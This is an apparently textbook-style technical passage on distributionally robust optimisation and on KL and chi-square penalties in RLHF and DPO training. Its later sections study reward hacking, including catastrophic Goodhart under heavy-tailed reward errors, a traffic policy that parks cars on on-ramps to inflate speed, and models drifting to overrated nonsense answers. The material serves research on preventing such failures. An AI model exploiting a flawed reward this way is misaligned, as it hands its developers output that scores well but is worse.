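*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 methods on census and traffic data, with 200 configurations of each method for every pair of training and target data. The robust methods included the cap, half chi-square, trimmed versions of both, and group training. They were competitive in three of the seven main settings and did worse in the others, and their results varied widely with the configuration. Ensembles of decision trees trained in the ordinary way were competitive in six of the seven. Their accuracy dropped about as much between the training and target populations as other methods' did, so they probably did well because they fitted the training population better.

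In a revision from August 2025 covering 8 data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the choice of ball or radius.

One reason robust training can fail to help is the kind of shift that occurs. Liu and colleagues studied 169 pairs of training and test distributions where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In at least 80% of them, most of the loss came from a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, rather than in the mix of inputs. They suspect missing variables. For example, a model of who earns over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California, where it was trained, and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding each person's English proficiency to the data raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%. Reweighting the Californian records could not have supplied that variable. Adding it brought no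 significant improvement in South Dakota.

The robust methods improved markedly when Liu and colleagues tuned them on records from the target population. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican records to the training data also helped, and it helped more when the records came from the kinds of people for whom the two populations differed most than when they were a random sample.

Knowing the groups in advance can matter just as much. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), the training data from the Adult dataset had equal numbers at each education level, while the test data kept the original mix. Average-loss training was only 0.08 accurate on the worst group, and standard robust training also did very badly. Group training reached 0.56, and a new method that also allows for uncertainty within each group did better still. *Benchmarking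 Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* provides 15 prediction tasks for comparisons like these, from areas such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own shift.

### Checking the worst-case weights

Before any of these comparisons, it is worth looking at the adversary's weights q, which robust training already computes. The effective sample size summarises them:

1/Σq²

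The effective sample size equals n when all n records have the same weight, and m when m records share all the weight equally. For the weights 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55, the sum of squares is 0.375, so the effective sample size is 1/0.375, or about 2.7 out of 4. The weights should come from a pass over all the data, since small batches distort them.

For a half chi-square ball, the effective sample size can be calculated before training if the adversary uses the whole radius r. The squared weights sum to (1 + 2D)/n, where D is the divergence, so the effective sample size is always n/(1 + 2r). In the digit test, the radius of 50 reduced 60,000 records to the equivalent of about 594.

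For KL, the effective sample size is at most n·e^(−D), and a single record can reduce it to nearly 1. If 999 records have a loss of 0, one has a loss of 10, and λ = 1, the high-loss record gets 96% of the weight and the effective sample size is 1.1.

One can compare the effective sample size with the size of the smallest group one wants to protect. If that group has 500 records and the effective sample size is 3, the adversary is concentrating on a few odd records instead of a group. In the penalty form, an effective sample size close to n means that the robust loss is nearly the average loss, either because λ is too large or because the model fits every record. In the ball form, the weights can stay uneven even when the model fits every record, because the adversary uses its whole radius on tiny differences in loss, so one also has to check the average training loss.

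The number does not show what the heavily weighted records are like, so somebody has to read them. One can take the hundred records with the largest weights, mix them with a hundred chosen at random, and have someone who knows the subject judge each one without seeing its weight. If wrong labels are much more common among the heavily weighted records, the labels need correcting. If those records are genuine and have something in common, such as a region or a type of customer, they can become a group for the adversary to reweight, or a reason to collect more data. Some may be impossible to predict from the available inputs. Their loss stays high whatever the model does, and giving them more weight leaves less for records the model could learn to predict.

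The last check is to compare the robust model with one trained on average loss, using held-out data and tuning both equally. When there are no group labels, Duchi and Namkoong suggest sorting the records by outcome into five equal groups, holding out a fifth of each, and choosing the settings with the lowest loss on the worst group. If the average-loss model does as well on the worst group and better overall, there is no reason to use the robust one.

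## Divergence penalties in language-model training

Developers usually finish training a language model on judgments about which of two answers people prefer. Since about 2020, the usual method has penalised the KL divergence of the trained model from the model before this stage, so the trained model takes the place of the adversary's Q. More recent methods put a divergence ball around the distribution of the preference data, and the adversary picks the worst distribution in it.

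### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices with a score, and the trainer adjusts the language model to score well. For a given prompt, let P be the old model's distribution over answers and Q the new model's. The trainer solves

max over Q of {E_Q[reward] − β · KL(Q, P)}

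This is the adversary's side of the KL penalty form, with reward in place of loss and β in place of λ, so the best model is the same exponential reweighting:

q* = p · exp(reward/β) / E_P[exp(reward/β)]

A robust decision-maker computes the worst Q to guard against it, whereas the trainer deploys the Q it computes. If the reward model overrates some answers, the new model gives those answers more weight, just as the adversary gave more weight to A's loss of 10. Suppose four equally likely answers get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10, but the last is nonsense with a true value of 0. At β = 5, the model that maximises the penalised reward produces the nonsense 62% of the time. The average reward rises from 4 to 7.0, while the average true value falls from 1.5 to 0.8.

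The penalty does come with a guarantee. Let f be the reward model's error, so that the true value of an answer is its reward minus f. The Donsker-Varadhan bound, applied to f/β, gives for every Q

E_Q[true value] ≥ E_Q[reward] − β · KL(Q, P) − β log E_P[exp(f/β)]

The last term does not depend on Q, so maximising the penalised reward also maximises a lower bound on the true value. In the example, the bound is 0.69 and the true value is 0.81. But the bound is useless when the average of exp(f/β) is infinite, as it is for heavy-tailed errors at every β.

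### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the problem lies in the KL penalty itself and not just in this bound. They build a bad model in three steps:

1. Pick a high reward t and a number c.
2. Raise the total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to one another.
3. Scale down all other answers to make room.

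Rewards above t now occur with probability c/t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. If the old probability of exceeding t was T, the KL divergence is about (c/t) · log((c/t)/T). For a heavy tail, log(1/T) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. This is what happens with c = 10, first when T = 1/t³ and then when T = e^(−t):

| t | New probability above t | KL, T = 1/t³ | Half chi-square, T = 1/t³ | KL, T = e^(−t) |
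|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 5,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 50,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 50,000,000 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, the trainer can gain 10 units of reward at almost no KL penalty, but the answers may be no better. If their true value has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero keeps its average near the old model's level even as the reward rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also prove that a language model can carry out the construction. The model writes one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any reweighting of finished answers, some model matches it.

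Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of quality. The weight exp((quality + error)/β) then splits into two factors, and the new model shifts towards good answers as much as it would without the error. If quality and error are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a penalty of β raises average quality by 1/β and average error by 4/β, so a fifth of the gain in reward comes from quality. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality grows without limit as β falls to zero, but this requires tails lighter than exponential. If quality is exponentially distributed with mean ½ and error with mean 1, the average reward grows without limit as β falls to 1, while average quality only doubles.

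Independence between quality and the reward model's errors matters. In one of the paper's examples, quality is standard normal, and the reward model makes mean-zero errors only on answers of ordinary quality. Keeping only the answers with the highest rewards then selects ordinary answers with large errors, and average quality ends up where it started.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. On random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, so a model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL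 divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. A KL penalty would therefore discourage a model from learning to produce that string.

The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed rewards do not strictly imply light-tailed errors. The theorem also does not show that training will find the bad model, since many other models score well too. Yet in earlier experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that true quality falls when a language model is optimised too hard against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

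### Chi-square penalties on the model

A chi-square penalty blocks this construction because the half chi-square column in the table grows without limit. As with losses in a half chi-square ball, the average error can rise by at most √(2D) times the error's standard deviation under P, where D is the half chi-square divergence, so a finite variance is enough to limit the rise. If T were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite, the divergence in the construction would shrink like 50/√t, and the construction would work despite the penalty.

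Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a bound on true reward. They call a reward function a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the states and actions that the starting policy visits. A policy is the rule an agent follows, and a language model is one example. Average speed is a proxy for good traffic flow when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed parks the cars it controls on the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves faster while the drivers behind them wait.

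Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of the remainder can rise by at most √(2D), so

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √(2D)) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and 2D = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same gain requires 2D = 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise. To keep the bound high, the trainer subtracts a multiple of √(2D) from the proxy reward.

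Laidlaw and colleagues also change the distribution that the penalty applies to. RLHF compares the two models' choices at each step. In their insulin simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin at every step, staying close to the starting policy each time, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise the divergence between the states and actions that the policies actually visit, estimating the density ratio with a separate network. For a chatbot that gives a single answer the two versions coincide. These are the median true rewards at the best penalty weight for each method (higher is better):

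| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomato-watering robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-square on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | |
| Chi-square on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | |
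| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

Having some penalty makes the most difference. Moving the penalty to states and actions makes a large difference in the insulin task, and the choice between KL and chi-square makes a clear difference only in the tomato-robot task. On the language model, the chi-square penalty scored 0.13 higher than KL, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The "true" reward in that experiment came from a larger reward model, not human judgment.

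Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this method picks its penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which nobody has in practice. Their own method brings back an adversary, who chooses the reward function. It may pick any true reward whose correlation with the proxy is ρ, and its best choice gives

worst-case true gain = ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(2D − (proxy gain)²)

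The term under the last root is the part of the policy's change that the proxy does not explain, and the adversary penalises exactly that part. In the two cases above, the formula gives 0.8 and −0.24, compared with 0.5 and −0.25. So robustness to an uncertain reward again leads to a chi-square penalty on the policy.

In the same five settings, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method, as expected since they trained for this, and were competitive on the true reward. But the earlier method also improved when they simply trained its density-ratio network for longer. The network had been missing states that the starting policy never visits, where the divergence should be infinite. They also tried a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and its advantage shrank when the true reward used a feature left out of training.

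Infinite penalties are a problem when a policy has to visit new states. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) survey methods that use a Wasserstein distance instead, for example when a robot learning from an expert starts in states the expert never visited.

For preference data there is a shortcut around the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, solves the formula for q* backwards, which gives reward = β log t plus a constant, where t = q/p. Assume that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(reward of a − reward of b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The constant cancels, and the loss on a pair in which people preferred a is

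−log σ(β log t(a) − β log t(b))

The trainer can minimise this directly over the language model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace log t with t + log t, the slope of the generator (t − 1)²/2 + t log t. They keep the KL part because half chi-square alone can give an answer zero probability, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the slope. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL solution can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely as before, while the mixed generator keeps the ratio below 11.

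In their example, the old model gives a decent answer half the time, a bad one 49% of the time, and two rare answers 0.5% of the time each. The decent answer is worth ½, one of the rare answers is worth 1, and the others are worth 0. If neither rare answer appears in the preference data, training may assign the value of 1 to the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the KL solution then gives that worthless answer 60% of the time, for an average value of 0.20, below the old model's 0.26. The mixed generator gives it 3% of the time, for an average of 0.47. Raising β improves the KL solution's average to at most about 0.42, near β = 0.22.

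Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the data cover the answers one wants to match, whereas DPO needs good coverage of every answer the model might produce. Their bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the ideal β depends on quantities nobody knows in advance.

### A ball around the preference data

These penalties all control how far the model moves, but none accounts for a change in whose preferences the model will encounter. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treat each record (a prompt, two answers and the preferred one) as the uncertain outcome Z and minimise the worst-case DPO loss over a KL or Wasserstein ball around the data. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore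 classifies the method as distributionally robust optimisation.

Suppose 90% of the people in the data prefer the first of two answers to a prompt. Ordinary DPO, given a flexible enough model, fits a preference probability of 0.9. A robust version, which trains against shifts in the data with a KL penalty of weight λ, fits odds of 9^(λ/(1+λ)) to 1. At λ = 1 the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the population later flips to 10/90, the average loss is 1.28 for the robust model and 2.08 for the ordinary one. If nothing changes, the robust model's loss is higher, at 0.40 compared with 0.33. As λ falls to zero, the fitted probability approaches 0.5, which favours neither answer.

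Xu and colleagues approximate both balls to make them practical for language models:

- For KL, they train with the usual exponential weights. They fix the temperature τ instead of solving for it from a radius, so this is the penalty form with λ = τ.
- For Wasserstein, they add a multiple of the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the record. This approximates a small ball with squared distance as the transport cost. Words have no gradient, so it requires a numerical representation of the text.

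They ran three kinds of test. In the first, a GPT-2 model learned from preferences that mostly rewarded fear in the text, and the evaluation gradually shifted towards rewarding anger. DPO was best near the training mix and got much worse further away, while both robust versions stayed stable. In the second, Llama models with 1 billion parameters learned from pairs of equally weighted goals, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five evaluation goals, three of which were not used in training.

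The third test trained on answers that a reward model had ranked best and worst out of ten, then measured accuracy on a public leaderboard. This is part of the results:

| Model size and method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1 billion, KL (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
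| 1 billion, Wasserstein (0.01) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 billion, KL (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein (0.005) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8 billion, KL (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The KL version did best at following instructions at every size, and at mathematics on the two larger models. The Wasserstein version was ahead only on the smallest model, by 0.01 in both mathematics and broad knowledge. Xu and colleagues did not run the Wasserstein version at 8 billion parameters because it required too much computation. The KL version was worse than DPO on multistep reasoning at every size, most clearly at 8 billion.

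These numbers are weak evidence about shifting preferences, because the leaderboard tests skills, not preferences. DPO scores 0.03 in mathematics at 8 billion parameters and 0.08 at 1 billion, which suggests that ordinary training damaged the larger model. The table has no row for the models before preference training, so the KL version may have improved them or only damaged them less. At τ = 0.005, a record whose loss is 0.03 higher than another's gets about 400 times the weight, so each step may depend on one or two records.

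Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply the balls to a method that keeps generating new answers. REBEL, the method they start from, works in rounds:

1. The current model writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores both.
2. The trainer takes the difference between the two scores and multiplies it by a step size η.
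3. The model learns, by least squares, to change the log-odds between the two answers by that amount.

Each round approximately maximises reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous round's model. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another and η = 0.5, the target is to raise the log-odds of the first over the second by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Sahu and Wells replace the average squared error with its worst case over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square ball. The first two use a gradient penalty and exponential weights, much as in robust DPO. The chi-square ball requires a search over a single number in each update. For a half chi-square ball of radius r, eliminating λ from the usual dual leaves

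min over s of {s + √(1 + 2r) · √(E_P[max(ℓ − s, 0)²])}

which is the same one-number search, with s in place of the earlier η.

Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the theory of robust DPO. Xu and colleagues had given a proof that the error in the model's parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. According to Sahu and Wells, the proof takes bounds that hold for a fixed model and applies them to a model chosen from the same data, which needs an extra argument. They supply that argument, then show under stronger conditions that both robust DPO and their own method reach the n^(−1/2) rate. The results assume that the log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to a normalising constant, and that the data stay informative under every distribution in the ball.

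Their experiments repeat the emotion and multi-goal tests and add one on a public data set of helpful and harmless conversations, which the models had not trained on. They report that the robust family beat earlier robust and ordinary methods across unseen mixtures of preferences, model sizes and amounts of data. Noisy reward scores are a risk here for the same reason that wrong labels are a risk in classification.

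The emotion and multi-goal tests use reward models in place of people, and the experimenters choose how the mixture changes. A real change of users might bring new prompts, new kinds of disagreement and careless labels all at once. When the data identify groups of users, Group Robust Preference Optimization instead trains against the worst weighting of those groups. Evidence from ordinary classifiers suggests that group labels are very useful.

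Both methods also keep the KL penalty on the model itself. DPO builds the penalty into its loss, and REBEL applies it in every round. A ball around the preference data therefore does not remove the penalty's weakness to heavy-tailed reward errors. Xu and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work.
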